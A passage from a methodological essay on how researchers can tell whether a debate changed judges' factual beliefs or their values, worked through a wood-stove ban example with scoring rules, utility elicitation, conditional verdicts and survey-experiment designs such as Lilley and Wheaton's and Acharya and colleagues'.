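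After the debate, researchers can also ask judges to rate the outcomes as they would have rated them beforehand, using the scale as they now understand it. Changes in how judges understand the scale don't affect the difference between these ratings and their current ones, but the method relies on judges remembering their earlier values correctly, which people often don't. A judge who has just changed sides may prefer to think that they always cared this much about winter deaths, and would then report no change in values even if the change was large.

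## Eliciting probabilities and utilities

The stove judge's final score of +18 would also follow if only the probability of fewer winter deaths had risen, to 0.96, or if only the utility of fewer deaths had risen, to 120, since both give 48 − 30. (A utility of 120 is off the top of the scale, but the researcher chose where the scale ends.)

Even a complete record of someone's choices isn't enough to determine whether their factual beliefs or their values changed. Economists would usually try to find out by looking at more choices, since people may act on beliefs that they don't report.

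### What choices leave open

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines a foreigner who tries to predict an election in a remote country by watching how a local expert bets. The expert believes that a certain candidate will win, but she also thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no amount of money would matter to her afterward, so she has no reason to bet on him. The foreigner wrongly concludes that she gives him no chance.

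Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that a prize is worth more to someone in some states of the world than in others. Baccelli also uses a milder, well-known case. Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks the two results equally likely. If she dies, he will enjoy money only half as much, so he bets as if her chance of survival were two in three. His choices satisfy every condition in the statistician Leonard Savage's classic theory of how choices reveal beliefs, but applying the theory to them gives a probability of two in three instead of the one in two he believes.

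The general result follows from simple algebra. For each possible state of the world, we can choose any positive number, multiply the person's probability for that state by it, and divide all their utilities in that state by it. If we then rescale the probabilities to add up to one, every option's expected utility changes by the same factor, so the person's ranking of the options stays the same. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane discussed this problem in 1990, and the economist Edi Karni has spent decades pressing other decision theorists to deal with it.

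To see what this means for the stove ban, simplify the case to two possibilities, that wood smoke at the city's level is deadly or that it is harmless, and consider two judges:

| | Probability that smoke is deadly | Utility of the ban if deadly | Probability that smoke is harmless | Utility of the ban if harmless | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.4 | +50 | 0.6 | −50 | −10 |
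| Second judge | 2/3 | +30 | 1/3 | −90 | −10 |

The first judge thinks smoke is probably harmless, while the second thinks it is probably deadly but is far more upset by a useless ban. If the second judge's utilities for every other policy differ from the first's in the same proportions, the two will agree about subsidies, stove inspections and any other policy the city might propose, and they will accept the same bets. A debate could therefore change the first judge's beliefs and values to match the second's without changing any of the first judge's choices.

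### Restoring a unique answer

Savage's theory settles on one way of dividing choices into beliefs and utilities by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. Baccelli points out that we can't test this assumption by observing choices, because the alternative division predicts the same ones. The assumption is reasonable for a $10 bet on something remote from the judge's life, but less so if the bet is on whether heating will become unaffordable and the judge heats with wood. If $10 would be worth 50% more to that judge in a winter when heating had become unaffordable, a judge who believed the probability of that outcome was 0.6 would bet as if it were 0.69.

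Another solution is to ask people to choose between lotteries whose probabilities the researcher supplies. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) derives both probabilities and utilities without assuming that a person has similar preferences in different states. In Baccelli's account of the method, Mr. Smith compares lotteries over results such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", with the chance of each result stated. His own estimate of the operation's chances doesn't affect these comparisons, so they reveal his utilities. If his preferences in the hypothetical lotteries agree with those behind his real bets, the researcher can divide the utilities out of the bets to find his probability that the operation succeeds.

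Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) proposed a related theory in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* explains that this theory relies on an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability and so doesn't guarantee a unique result. The earlier theory by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. Jacques Drèze began a line of work on people who can influence the events they bet on, such as an archer betting on his own aim, but it is little help here because a judge can't affect whether smoke kills.

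Baccelli's main objection to hypothetical lotteries is that many of the comparisons aren't choices anyone could make, such as between holding one set of beliefs and holding another. He still argues that any complete solution has to use something beyond choices. This is a serious concession for an economist committed to observed behaviour, but survey researchers already rely on what people tell them. An item that begins "Suppose that between 50 and 100 fewer residents die each winter" elicits a simple hypothetical preference of this kind. Together with a separate question about how likely that outcome is, it gives one probability and one utility, provided the judge answers both sincerely and uses the scales consistently.

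### Asking for a probability

In the simplest method, direct report, the researcher reads out the claim, asks for a probability from 0 to 100 percent, and repeats the answer in another form ("so seven chances in ten?") to catch slips. For a quantity such as the number of deaths prevented, *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, by the economist P.J. Healy, recommends dividing the possible values into bins and asking for the probability of each. In the stove case, the bins might be no reduction, fewer than 50 deaths prevented, 50 to 100, and more than 100. The answers should add up to 100 percent, and if the total is far off, the judge probably hasn't understood the task.

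Judges who are asked directly for a probability lose no money by answering carelessly, so economists often pay for accuracy. Suppose the researcher has unpublished measurements showing whether wood smoke makes up more than half of the fine particles in the city's winter air. The judge reports a probability q that it does. Under a quadratic scoring rule with a top payment of $8, the judge receives 8 × (1 − (1 − q)²) dollars if the claim is true and 8 × (1 − q²) dollars if it is false. The table shows these payments and the average payment a judge should expect if they believe the probability is 0.7.

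| Report | Payment if true | Payment if false | Expected payment at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.6 | $6.72 | $5.12 | $6.24 |
| 0.7 | $7.28 | $4.08 | $6.32 |
| 0.8 | $7.68 | $2.88 | $6.24 |
| 0.9 | $7.92 | $1.52 | $6.00 |

Reporting q when one believes p lowers expected earnings by 8 × (q − p)² dollars, so honest reporting pays best. The incentive is weak, however, since a judge who believes 0.7 but reports 0.6 gives up only eight cents in expected earnings.

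A bigger problem is that a report of 0.5 earns $6 whatever the truth is, as the top row of the table shows. Holt (2026) notes in *Belief elicitation and learning* that someone who dislikes risk can therefore avoid all risk by giving an answer that contains no information. A cautious judge who believes 0.7 may report 0.6, and a debate that only made the judge more cautious would seem to have changed their beliefs.

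Holt recommends a menu of choices instead, and Healy's toolbox gives a version of one. In each row of a list, the judge chooses between two ways of winning $10:

- Option A pays $10 if the claim is true.
- Option B pays $10 with a stated probability, which rises from 0% in the first row to 100% in the last.

A judge who believes the claim has a 70% chance of being true should choose A in every row up to 70% and B after that. The researcher then draws one row at random and carries out the judge's choice. Switching at 50% would be a mistake, because if the 60% row were drawn, the judge would get a 60% chance of the money instead of 70%. Both options pay either $10 or nothing, so a cautious judge and a reckless one should switch at the same row. Healy points out in *Explaining the BDM* that such lists work as long as people never choose a plainly worse gamble. In practice, the judge can type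 in the switching probability without seeing all the rows.

Experimenters can also correct the scoring rule by rewarding people with chances of winning a fixed prize instead of with dollars. This version, the binarized scoring rule, should work whatever a person's attitude to risk, too. Neither correction helps with state-dependent utility, since the judge who heats with wood still values the prize more in a winter when bills are high.

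### When explaining the payment makes answers worse

Many economists already preferred the binarized rule when Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people respond to it as the theory predicts, in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, for example eight in ten, and asked them to report how likely red was. The students had nothing to work out, so the experimenters knew what an honest answer would be.

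All the students were told that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of winning $8. One group also saw, for every report they considered, the exact chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue. In that group, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that didn't see these chances. When the true probability was not 50%, the figures were 52.8% and 20.3%, and false reports in the group that saw the chances tended to err toward 50%.

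The payoffs may explain the false reports. If the true probability of red is 0.8, honest reporting wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue. Reporting 0.7 changes those chances to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because red is four times as likely as blue, but it can look attractive because it gives up 5 percentage points on red to gain 15 on blue. One participant explained that staying at 50% gave a 75% chance of the money whichever urn came up. In another group, students learned the payoffs gradually through feedback after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.2% by the last two rounds.

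Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull toward the centre, though a reanalysis can't show whether other participants would behave the same way. Healy and Kagel ran new experiments and report very little misreporting on easy questions, whether they used the scoring rule or a price list. Withholding the payoff details also worked well but wasn't necessary. When they repeated the Danz experiment, the results depended on the screen design. Displaying detailed payoffs can therefore distort answers badly, though it doesn't always, and a debate study has little to gain from it. It is safer to tell judges that honest answers give them the best chance of winning and to offer the details to anyone who asks.

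A pull toward the centre would matter a good deal in the stove case. Suppose the judge's probability of fewer deaths rises from 0.4 to 0.7, but the judge reports 0.45 and 0.6, each halfway between the actual probability and 0.5. The belief part would then be 7.5 points instead of 15, and the researcher would conclude that the debate had informed the judge half as much as it did.

### Claims that nobody will settle

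All these payments require a known answer, which the claim about winter deaths will never have. The researcher can instead pay judges for predictions about a similar claim whose answer is known. For example, if another city banned wood stoves ten years ago, judges can predict what happened to smoke levels there, provided the debaters don't mention it. A judge may think the other city is different, so the researcher should also ask the unpaid question about the judge's own city. If the debate changes the unpaid answer a lot but not the paid one, the judge may have learned something specific to their own city, or may be giving the unpaid answer out of loyalty to a side.

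Experimenters could also pay judges according to the later estimate of a panel of epidemiologists. Judges will then report what they expect the panel to conclude, which differs from their own belief if they distrust epidemiologists.

Unpaid questions may be good enough. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared paid methods with simply asking people online, and found that the theoretical advantages of paying didn't always produce better data. In partisan quiz experiments, Prior and colleagues also found that asking people to be accurate worked about as well as paying them. An AI judge has no use for payment, so a plain question is the natural choice there.

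The researcher can still check how each judge uses the probability scale by including a few questions with known chances, such as questions about the urns. A judge who reports 0.7 when told that the chance is 0.8 is probably distorting other answers too. Danz and colleagues mention that Offerman and colleagues used such questions in 2009 to correct people's reports afterward. The correction assumes that judges distort their answers about an uncertain claim, such as the one about smoke, as much as they distort a stated chance, and few debate studies could verify this.

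### Asking for a utility

No future event will show whether a judge was right to give fewer winter deaths a utility of +50. Researchers therefore have to rely on answers to hypothetical questions, and the errors in those answers depend on the kind of question.

An anchored rating is the quickest method. If an ordinary winter is rated 0, the +100 anchor might be the free rebuilding of every school in the city, and the −100 anchor a fire that destroys its libraries and museums while they are empty. In the stove case, the judge's ratings are +50 and −50 before the debate and +60 and −40 after it. These numbers are usable only if a step from 50 to 60 represents as much good as a step from 10 to 20. People often don't use scales that way. They favour round numbers and tend to spread their answers over the available range, so adding one terrible outcome to the list can lead them to rate the others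 as milder.

The standard gamble gives the numbers a firmer meaning. The judge chooses between a certain outcome, 50 to 100 fewer deaths, and a gamble that gives the rebuilt schools with probability q and an ordinary winter otherwise. The researcher varies q until the judge is indifferent. The two options then have the same expected utility, so the utility of fewer deaths is 100 × q. If the judge is indifferent at 0.5 before the debate and 0.6 after it, that utility has risen from +50 to +60. For the heating problem, the judge chooses between the certain loss and a gamble with a probability q of the fire. Indifference at 0.5 before the debate and 0.4 after it gives utilities of −50 and −40.

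The calculation is valid only if the judge weighs probabilities as expected-utility theory requires. Many people overvalue certainty, so they demand a very high q before giving up a sure benefit, or accept a high risk of disaster to avoid a sure loss. Both tendencies push the measured utilities away from zero. A debater who dwells on the danger of gambling with public health might also make the judge more cautious in general, and the judge would then seem to care more about deaths. Asking the judge about an unrelated gamble before and after the debate would help to detect this, but might not detect all of it. As Healy warns, attitudes to risk vary so much by context that a measurement in one often predicts little in another.

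Trade-off questions avoid gambles. The researcher asks how many additional households with unaffordable heating the judge would accept in return for 50 to 100 fewer deaths, with both effects certain. A judge with utilities of +50 and −50 should say 1,000. After the debate, with utilities of +60 and −40, the judge should say 1,500, if the harm grows in proportion to the number of households. The answer gives only the ratio of the two utilities, so it would also be 1,500 if the judge cared 50% more about deaths and the same as before about bills. But only the ratio matters for predicting which side the judge takes, because multiplying both utilities by the same positive number never turns an opponent of the ban into a supporter.

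Answers to trade-off questions depend on which quantity the judge has to supply. A judge who would burden 1,000 households to save 75 lives may say 150 when asked how many lives would justify burdening 1,000 households. People tend to give extra weight to the quantity they answer in and to whatever they have to give up. Asking both questions shows how large this effect is. Asking about 500 lives as well can show whether the judge is giving a rate of exchange, since one who again answers 1,000 households is expressing a general concern for life instead.

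Swing weighting, which comes from decision analysis, measures weights directly. The judge imagines a city with the worst result on both counts, where smoke kills as many people as now and 1,000 more households can't afford heating. The judge gives 100 points to the improvement they would make first, then scores the other relative to it. If both get 100 before the debate, each has a weight of 0.5. If preventing the deaths gets 100 afterward and relieving the households gets 67, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

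Swing weighting is better than asking whether health matters more than money, because that question has no answer until someone specifies how much of each. But judges often ignore the specified amounts and give nearly the same points when the researcher doubles the number of households. They also tend to give a consideration more total weight when the researcher lists it as two items. And since the weights must add up to one, a rise in one forces a fall in another, so the method can't show which concern changed.

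A debate study with limited time could give everyone ratings and two-way trade-off questions, and give the standard gamble to a random subset. The trade-off questions are closest to the issue that decides the verdict, and the ratings show which side of the ratio changed.

### Values formed during the questioning

A more basic objection to all four methods is that the judge may have had no utility for fewer winter deaths until someone asked. Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* contrasts the view that people have a ready answer to any question about their values with the view that they hold only a few basic values and have to work out the rest. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) draws on experiments in which people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, then set a higher selling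 price on the bet they turned down. The two answers would agree if a fixed preference lay behind both.

On this view, the stove judge's +50 may have been an improvised number, and the +60 may be the first considered opinion the judge has had. The researcher would report that the debate had changed the judge's values when in fact it had helped to form one. (Beliefs about smoke could be improvised just as easily.)

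The objection is strongest for unfamiliar trade-offs, and researchers can test how far it applies in a particular study. If the rating, the gamble and the trade-off all put a judge's utility near +50 before the debate, the judge is unlikely to have been making it up each time. If they give +20, +50 and +90, the judge had no settled value to change. Researchers should report results separately for these two kinds of judge.

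A control group that hears no debate and answers the same questions twice gives a more direct measure. Suppose the average utility of fewer deaths rises from 50 to 54 in the control group and from 50 to 60 among judges who heard the debate. The questioning alone then accounts for about 4 of the 10 points. The control group also shows how much individual answers change without a debate. If those changes have a standard deviation of 12 points, a 10-point rise in one judge is very little evidence that the debate had an effect. With 200 judges in each group and the same spread in both, the 6-point difference between the averages has a standard error of 1.2 and would be hard to attribute to chance.

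Some control judges should write down their own thoughts about stoves for as long as the other judges listen to the debate. If the control judges' utilities also reach 60, the judges who heard the debate would have reached the same view by reflection. If the two groups end up with different utilities, the debaters caused the difference.

Judges can also state a range at the start. Someone who says "anywhere from 30 to 80" and later settles on 60 has become more definite, whereas someone who settles on 95, outside that range, has changed their estimate.

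Forming a value may still be harmful even when it displaces no earlier one, because a person who relies on the judge's verdict has reason to care if the more skilful debater decides what the judge comes to value. An experiment could test for this by taking similar judges with no settled value and varying which side has the stronger debater. If the judges' utilities follow the stronger side, there is reason for concern even though their values were newly formed.

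### Testing the numbers against the verdict

Researchers can use the elicited probabilities and utilities to calculate each judge's support and compare it with the judge's verdict. The comparison should cover the side the judge took, the size of the score and the change over the debate. Repeating the calculation with the group's average utilities tests whether the judge's own utilities predict the verdict better. If they don't, the answers to the value items contain little information about that judge, whatever their average shows.

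In *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, Schotter and Trevino (2013) surveyed laboratory work and concluded that the beliefs people report are meaningful despite the problems. But a poor elicitation method can make a real cause look irrelevant. Danz and colleagues repeated Niederle and Vesterlund's experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When they withheld the payoff details, men were more overconfident than women, and this helped to explain the gap in entry, as in the original study. When they displayed the details, the reported beliefs bunched toward the centre, the difference in confidence disappeared, and confidence no longer helped to explain the gap.

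When the calculated support doesn't match the verdicts, a researcher should suspect the measurements before concluding that judges don't weigh outcomes. Asking each item twice shows how much of the mismatch is noise. If a large mismatch remains, the judges may be applying a rule or thinking of an outcome that isn't on the list, and dividing their change of verdict into belief and value parts would be misleading. The researcher can still report that the average probability and average utility both rose, without claiming that either produced the verdict. The researcher shouldn't adjust the utilities until the calculated support matches the verdicts, because that would attribute the whole mismatch to values.

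A good match between calculated support and a judge's verdicts does not establish that the elicited probabilities and utilities are correct, because different combinations can produce the same support. The two judges in the table above both have a calculated support of −10, so a researcher who mistook one for the other would predict every verdict correctly while being wrong about what the judge believes and cares about. Their answers differ only when they are told which facts to assume. If told that the smoke is deadly, the first judge would support the ban at +50 and the second at +30.

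## Asking for verdicts with the facts stipulated

Answers like those two are conditional verdicts, which judges give on facts the researcher tells them to assume. The researcher states those facts in the policy question: "Assume that the ban would prevent between 50 and 100 deaths each winter and would make 1,000 more households spend over a tenth of their income on heat. Would you support it?" If a judge's answer changes between the start and end of a debate, the reason can't be a new belief about the number of deaths or households, because the question fixed both.

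The researcher can stipulate probabilities in the same way. After the debate in the stove case, the researcher asks the judge for a verdict assuming the probabilities are still 0.4 for fewer deaths and 0.6 for unaffordable heating. With the new utilities of +60 and −40, support is 24 − 24 = 0. The value part is the 10-point rise from the original −10. Before the debate, the researcher asks the judge for a verdict assuming probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. With the old utilities, support is 35 − 30 = +5, so the belief part is 15 points.

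| | Assuming 0.4 and 0.6 | Assuming 0.7 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | −10 | +5 |
| After the debate | 0 | +18 |

The debate adds 10 points under the old probabilities and 13 under the new ones, and the difference of 3 is the joint term.

The method also suits judges who follow an absolute rule against such bans, because they never have to rate an outcome. If a debater persuades a judge to abandon that rule, the judge's conditional verdicts will change, but their ratings of deaths and heating bills might not.

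The researcher can't know before the debate which probabilities the judge will hold after it, but can ask for verdicts at several probabilities and interpolate. If the judge's verdict follows the sum, support rises linearly with the probability of fewer deaths, from −30 at zero to +20 at certainty, so two questions are enough to find the +5 at 0.7. A third question can be used to check whether the relationship is linear.

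If a verdict changes while the facts are stipulated, changed beliefs about those facts can't be the cause. But the cause could still be a cue about who opposes the ban or a different use of the support scale, so this design needs a control group too.

### Whether people can predict their own reactions

The +5 in the table is the judge's prediction of what they would think if they held a belief they don't hold. Lilley and Wheaton, whose method of comparing predicted with actual answers was mentioned earlier, tested such predictions on about 2,000 people from Prolific's American panel. Each person answered on five of nine issues, which included gun control, climate change, taxes on the top 1% and affirmative action.

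For each issue, everyone first guessed a figure from a named source. On policing, they guessed what share of the people whom police shot dead between 2015 and 2020 were Black, according to the Washington Post's database. (It was 26.4%.) The next step depended on the arm of the experiment, which the survey software drew afresh for each issue:

- People in the control arm answered two related questions, such as whether the police are systemically racist and whether to move police funding to social services.
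- People in the true-fact arm learned the correct figure and then answered the same two questions.
- People in the hypothetical arm saw three possible figures on separate pages. One was correct, but nothing marked it as such. For each figure, they said how they would answer one of the two questions if that figure were true.

Lilley and Wheaton recoded the answers so that higher numbers always meant movement in the direction the fact should push people. People in the hypothetical arm said the correct figure would move their views that way, giving clearly higher answers than the control arm. Answers in the true-fact arm did not differ detectably from the control arm's. When the researchers analysed each issue separately, the gap between the hypothetical and true-fact arms was statistically significant on five of the nine.

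UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information* gives an example about crime. Participants knew that New York and Los Angeles, the largest cities with Democratic mayors, averaged 6.7 murders per 100,000 people in 2020. They guessed the rate in Fort Worth and Jacksonville, the largest cities with Republican mayors, which was actually 13.5. Many said that such a rate would make them think better of Democratic mayors' policies on crime, but people who learned that it was true gave much the same answers as the control group. Those who didn't change their views as they had predicted were mostly Republicans.

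At the end of the survey, people in the hypothetical arm learned the correct figures and answered both questions on each issue. They had already committed to a predicted answer on one of the two, which Lilley and Wheaton call the constrained question, and they mostly kept to it. On the unconstrained question, the gap was almost as large as in the main comparison. In a follow-up survey a week later, the gap had reopened on the constrained question too, though it was still smaller than on the unconstrained one.

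### Motivated reasoning and other explanations

Lilley and Wheaton attribute this to motivated reasoning. People like to see themselves as open-minded, and while the fact is hypothetical they can say they are without conceding anything. Once the fact is real, changing their view would mean conceding a point to the other side, so they find a reason not to.

Alternatively, people may have reasonably distrusted the figure. UCLA Anderson Review argues that they must have considered the source reliable, since they said its figures would change their minds. This is only partly convincing, because someone can accept a figure for the sake of argument and still suspect, when it is presented as true, that the researchers chose two unrepresentative cities.

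Another is hypothetical bias, people's tendency to overstate what they would do in an imagined situation, whether or not they have a political motive. The design may have encouraged it, because people who see three different murder rates on three pages, with the same question under each, will probably feel that their answers should differ. People in the true-fact arm saw at most one figure. Analyzing only the first page each person saw would remove this contrast.

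The best evidence for motivated reasoning is that the gap between predicted and actual change was larger when the fact was unwelcome to the person's own side. But this could happen without any political motive if people simply overstate all their reactions. Lilley and Wheaton classed a fact as unwelcome to one side if it lay further from that side's typical guess than from the other side's, so unwelcome facts were also more surprising, and people probably predicted bigger reactions to them. Suppose everyone changes half as much as they predict. Someone who predicts a change of 1 point on the five-point scale then falls short by 0.5, and someone who predicts 0.2 falls short by 0.1. Comparing the gap as a share of the predicted change would be a fairer test.

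Other evidence makes some political motive likely. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided hypothetical questions. He asked people for a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. He then showed them a message saying that the answer was higher or lower than their number, and asked whether the message was true. Since they thought both directions equally likely, the message gave them no reason to trust or distrust it. They still tended to trust messages that favoured their party, on topics including immigration, crime and climate change. This shows bias in deciding what to believe, whereas Lilley and Wheaton's participants may have believed the figure but failed to draw the conclusion.

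The obvious explanation for the result on the constrained question is consistency pressure, since people don't like to contradict what they said a few minutes earlier. When Lilley and Wheaton registered the experiment, they wrote that if people kept to their predictions better on the constrained question than on the other one, this would suggest a "demand effect rather than a true de-biasing". They found that pattern, yet in the working paper they present it as a limited way of reducing bias. The follow-up supports the more sceptical reading, because most of the benefit had gone once people had a week to forget their answers.

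Answers to the unconstrained question also have an innocent explanation. People may not connect a fact with a second question unless someone asks them to, as a hypothetical question does. Coppock and Green (2022) found in survey experiments, some with ordinary people and some with political elites, that one attitude can change without related ones changing.

People in this experiment clearly overestimated their own reactions, but the reason is uncertain. Facts can still change political views. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports a survey experiment in which they did. Rand Paul's article on the flat tax also shifted opinion in both parties, though it mixed facts with appeals to fairness.

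The choice of questions makes the result harder to apply to the stove case. Lilley and Wheaton call all eighteen outcome questions "normative", but at least five, as worded in the registration, ask about facts. These include whether human activity is the main cause of global warming, whether gun control reduces violent crime, and whether most rich people owe their wealth to inheritance or family privilege. A person who learns that 19 of the 20 hottest years on record have come since 2000 has learned little about what causes warming, and can reasonably leave their answer to that question unchanged. Most of the other questions ask for policy verdicts. None of the eighteen measures values in the narrow sense of how good or bad a person thinks an outcome is.

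The main lesson for a debate study is to compare conditional verdicts only with other conditional verdicts. If the judge overstates by the same amount before and after the debate, the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. But the error stays in the belief part if the researcher calculates it by subtracting an ordinary verdict from a conditional one. For example, a judge whose ordinary verdict is −10 might predict +5 if convinced about the deaths, but would move only to −4 if actually convinced. The researcher would record a change of 15 points when the real change was 6.

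Consistency pressure can instead make the value part look too small. A judge who answered −10 under certain assumptions an hour earlier may repeat that answer after the debate to avoid looking fickle, even if their values have changed. To check for this, the researcher can ask a random half of the judges for conditional verdicts only after the debate and compare their answers with the other half's post-debate answers.

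### Inferring weights from many cases

Judges are less likely to repeat earlier answers if they give verdicts on thirty imaginary cities instead of one, because few people can remember thirty scores. Each description states the facts, so the pattern of verdicts also shows the researcher how much weight the judge gives each fact.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues developed this approach, and their best-known use of it settled a dispute over police ammunition. In 1974 the Denver police decided to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones. Their chief said that hollow-point bullets flatten on impact, which makes them better at stopping an attacker and less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups replied that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which cause worse injuries. Each side cited ballistics experts. Hammond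 and Leonard Adelman, who published their account in 1976, saw that politicians were arguing about ballistics and the experts were recommending policy.

Hammond and Adelman separated the value judgments from the factual ones. Policymakers said they cared about how well a bullet stopped an attacker, how badly it injured people and how much it endangered bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each of these. Hammond and Adelman then gave the three considerations equal weight, combined them with the experts' ratings, and found a bullet that did better than the existing one on all three. The police and the city council accepted it.

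The case shows that a city can take its facts from one group and its values from another, but it is weaker evidence about weights. Anyone who cared about those three things, in whatever proportions, would have preferred the new bullet to the old one, so the weights mattered only for choosing among the new candidates. The stove ban is harder because a policy that saves lives and raises bills is better in one respect and worse in the other.

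To infer weights, the researcher has each judge rate many cases and runs a regression for that judge, with the verdict as the outcome and the stated facts as predictors. Suppose the stove judge rates a ban in thirty imaginary cities that differ in how many deaths it would prevent and how many households would struggle to pay for heat. The regression might give these results:

| | Effect on support before the debate | Effect on support after the debate |
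|---|---|---|
| 15 more deaths prevented | +10 | +12 |
| 200 more households with unaffordable heating | −10 | −8 |

Preventing 75 deaths is worth 50 points before the debate and 60 afterward. Burdening 1,000 households subtracts 50 points before the debate and 40 afterward. These are the utilities in the original example, and the judge never had to state them.

People are often poor at describing their own weights. Researchers in Hammond's tradition found that participants' stated weights didn't match those implied by their verdicts. Yet participants did quite well at picking out their own weights from several sets, so they seem to know more about their priorities than they can put into numbers.

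Dhami and Ayton's 2001 study of bail decisions in Britain shows how to check the results. They gave 81 judges 41 imaginary cases, each described by nine facts, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. Seven cases were duplicates, which showed how consistently each judge decided. Dhami and Ayton left another seven out when fitting the weights, to test whether the weights predicted new decisions. A debate study needs duplicates in both rounds, because if a judge rates the same city 20 points apart within one round, there is little reason to trust a small change in that judge's weights between rounds.

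A regression can predict verdicts well even when the judge is applying a simple rule, such as opposing any ban that burdens more than 500 households, rather than weighing considerations. If a debater persuaded that judge to raise the limit to 800, the regression would show a lower weight on heating bills. The judge's values would have changed, but the lower weight would describe that change badly. Plotting the verdicts against the number of households would reveal the sudden drop in support at the limit.

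In real cities, a ban that affects more stoves usually both prevents more deaths and burdens more households. If the imaginary cities follow the same pattern, the regression can't separate the two effects precisely. If they don't, some will look absurd, and judges may stop taking the facts seriously.

### Stating the facts to only some judges

Researchers can also tell some randomly chosen judges the facts and leave the rest to their own beliefs. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, worked out what this comparison can show. The researcher randomises the treatment, such as a debate, and separately randomises who receives a statement that fixes a mediator, here the beliefs through which the debate may work. The treatment's effect among people who receive the statement is the controlled direct effect. Subtracting it from the effect among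 everyone else gives the eliminated effect, how much of the treatment's effect disappears when the researcher supplies the facts.

In one example from Acharya and colleagues, participants rated imaginary US Supreme Court nominees who differed in race, age, experience and other respects, and about half also saw each nominee's party. Among the 583 Democrats, those who didn't see the party favoured Black nominees over white ones. Stating the party reduced that preference, and Acharya and colleagues conclude that guesses about party help to explain it. Participants didn't have to report their guesses, so the design avoids the strong assumptions that researchers need when they measure a mediator instead of setting it.

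The price is that the eliminated effect combines two things. One is the indirect effect, which arises because the treatment changes the belief. The other is an interaction, which arises because the treatment has a different effect at the stated facts than at the facts people would otherwise assume. The design cannot separate them. In the stove case, the eliminated effect therefore depends on which facts the researcher states:

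| Facts stated | Support without the debate | Support after the debate | Effect of the debate | Eliminated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | +18 | 28 | |
| Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 | +5 | +18 | 13 | 15 |
| Both outcomes certain | 0 | +20 | 20 | 8 |

The eliminated effect is the belief part plus the joint term under the old probabilities, and the belief part alone under the new ones. It is only 8 when both outcomes are certain, because the changed utilities matter more when the outcomes are more likely.

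The eliminated effect can be nonzero even when no belief has changed. A debate that changed only the utilities would raise support by 10 points among judges who relied on their own beliefs and by 20 among judges who assumed that both outcomes were certain, so the eliminated effect would be −10. Researchers can limit this problem by stating probabilities close to those that judges hold without the debate, which brings the controlled direct effect close to the value part.

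Acharya and colleagues found something similar when they repeated an experiment by Tomz and Weeks on whether Americans would support attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. People were somewhat less willing to attack a democracy than a non-democracy, though the difference was not statistically significant in this sample of 1,247. Among those who also read that the country wanted the weapons for a regional conflict, the difference was more than twice as large. Because supplying this fact increased the effect, interpreting the eliminated effect as the share that beliefs explain would give a negative share.

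### Facts that judges reject or supply themselves

All these designs fail to some extent if judges don't accept what the researcher tells them to assume. Suppose the stove judge, who now puts the probability of fewer deaths at 0.7, is told to assume 0.4 but answers as if it were 0.55. Support is then 33 − 24 = +9 instead of 0, and the researcher attributes 19 points of the change to values instead of the correct 10. A debater who makes a strong factual case is especially likely to cause this error, because the judge will find it hard to go back to the old beliefs. The researcher would then overstate how much the debaters who informed the judge best had changed the judge's values.

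Researchers can check whether participants accept the stipulated facts by asking, "In the situation you have just imagined, how likely is it that the ban prevents deaths?" Setting the question in an imaginary town also helps, but participants still apply general lessons to it. Someone who has just learned that wood smoke is deadly won't believe in a smoky town where nobody gets ill. The description needs to explain the low death toll, for example by saying that the stoves are all downwind of the houses.

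Stating a fact can also make it seem more important. A question that gives the exact number of deaths may lead the judge to think mainly about deaths, whatever the number is. Giving the same amount of detail about heating bills makes this less likely.

Facts that the question leaves out are harder to handle. The Democrats who rated court nominees seem to have inferred a party when they didn't see one, and judges will likewise fill in what they don't know about the ban. In the earlier example, news about warm public rooms made illness seem less likely and so changed the utility of unaffordable heating from −50 to −40. If the question fixes the chance of unaffordable heating but doesn't mention illness, the conditional verdict rises by 10 points, 6 of which come from that news. If the question also stipulates that half of those affected will fall ill, as the judge first believed, support after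 the debate is 24 − 30 = −6, and the value part is 4.

Judges may also fill the gaps in ways that suit their values. Barron and colleagues found that answering moral questions pushed people's factual answers toward their own political side. A judge who has come to care more about winter deaths might therefore start to assume, without new evidence, that the ban would be cheap to enforce. Both changes would raise the conditional verdict, and the researcher would count the whole rise as a change of values.

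Adding "and nothing else changes" to the question helps a little, though few people can imagine a ban with no side effects. A better approach is to run a pilot in which judges explain what they assumed about the ban, and then state the most common assumptions in the main study. The pilot judges should hear the debate first, because it may lead them to make assumptions they wouldn't otherwise make.

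## Randomising factual and value arguments

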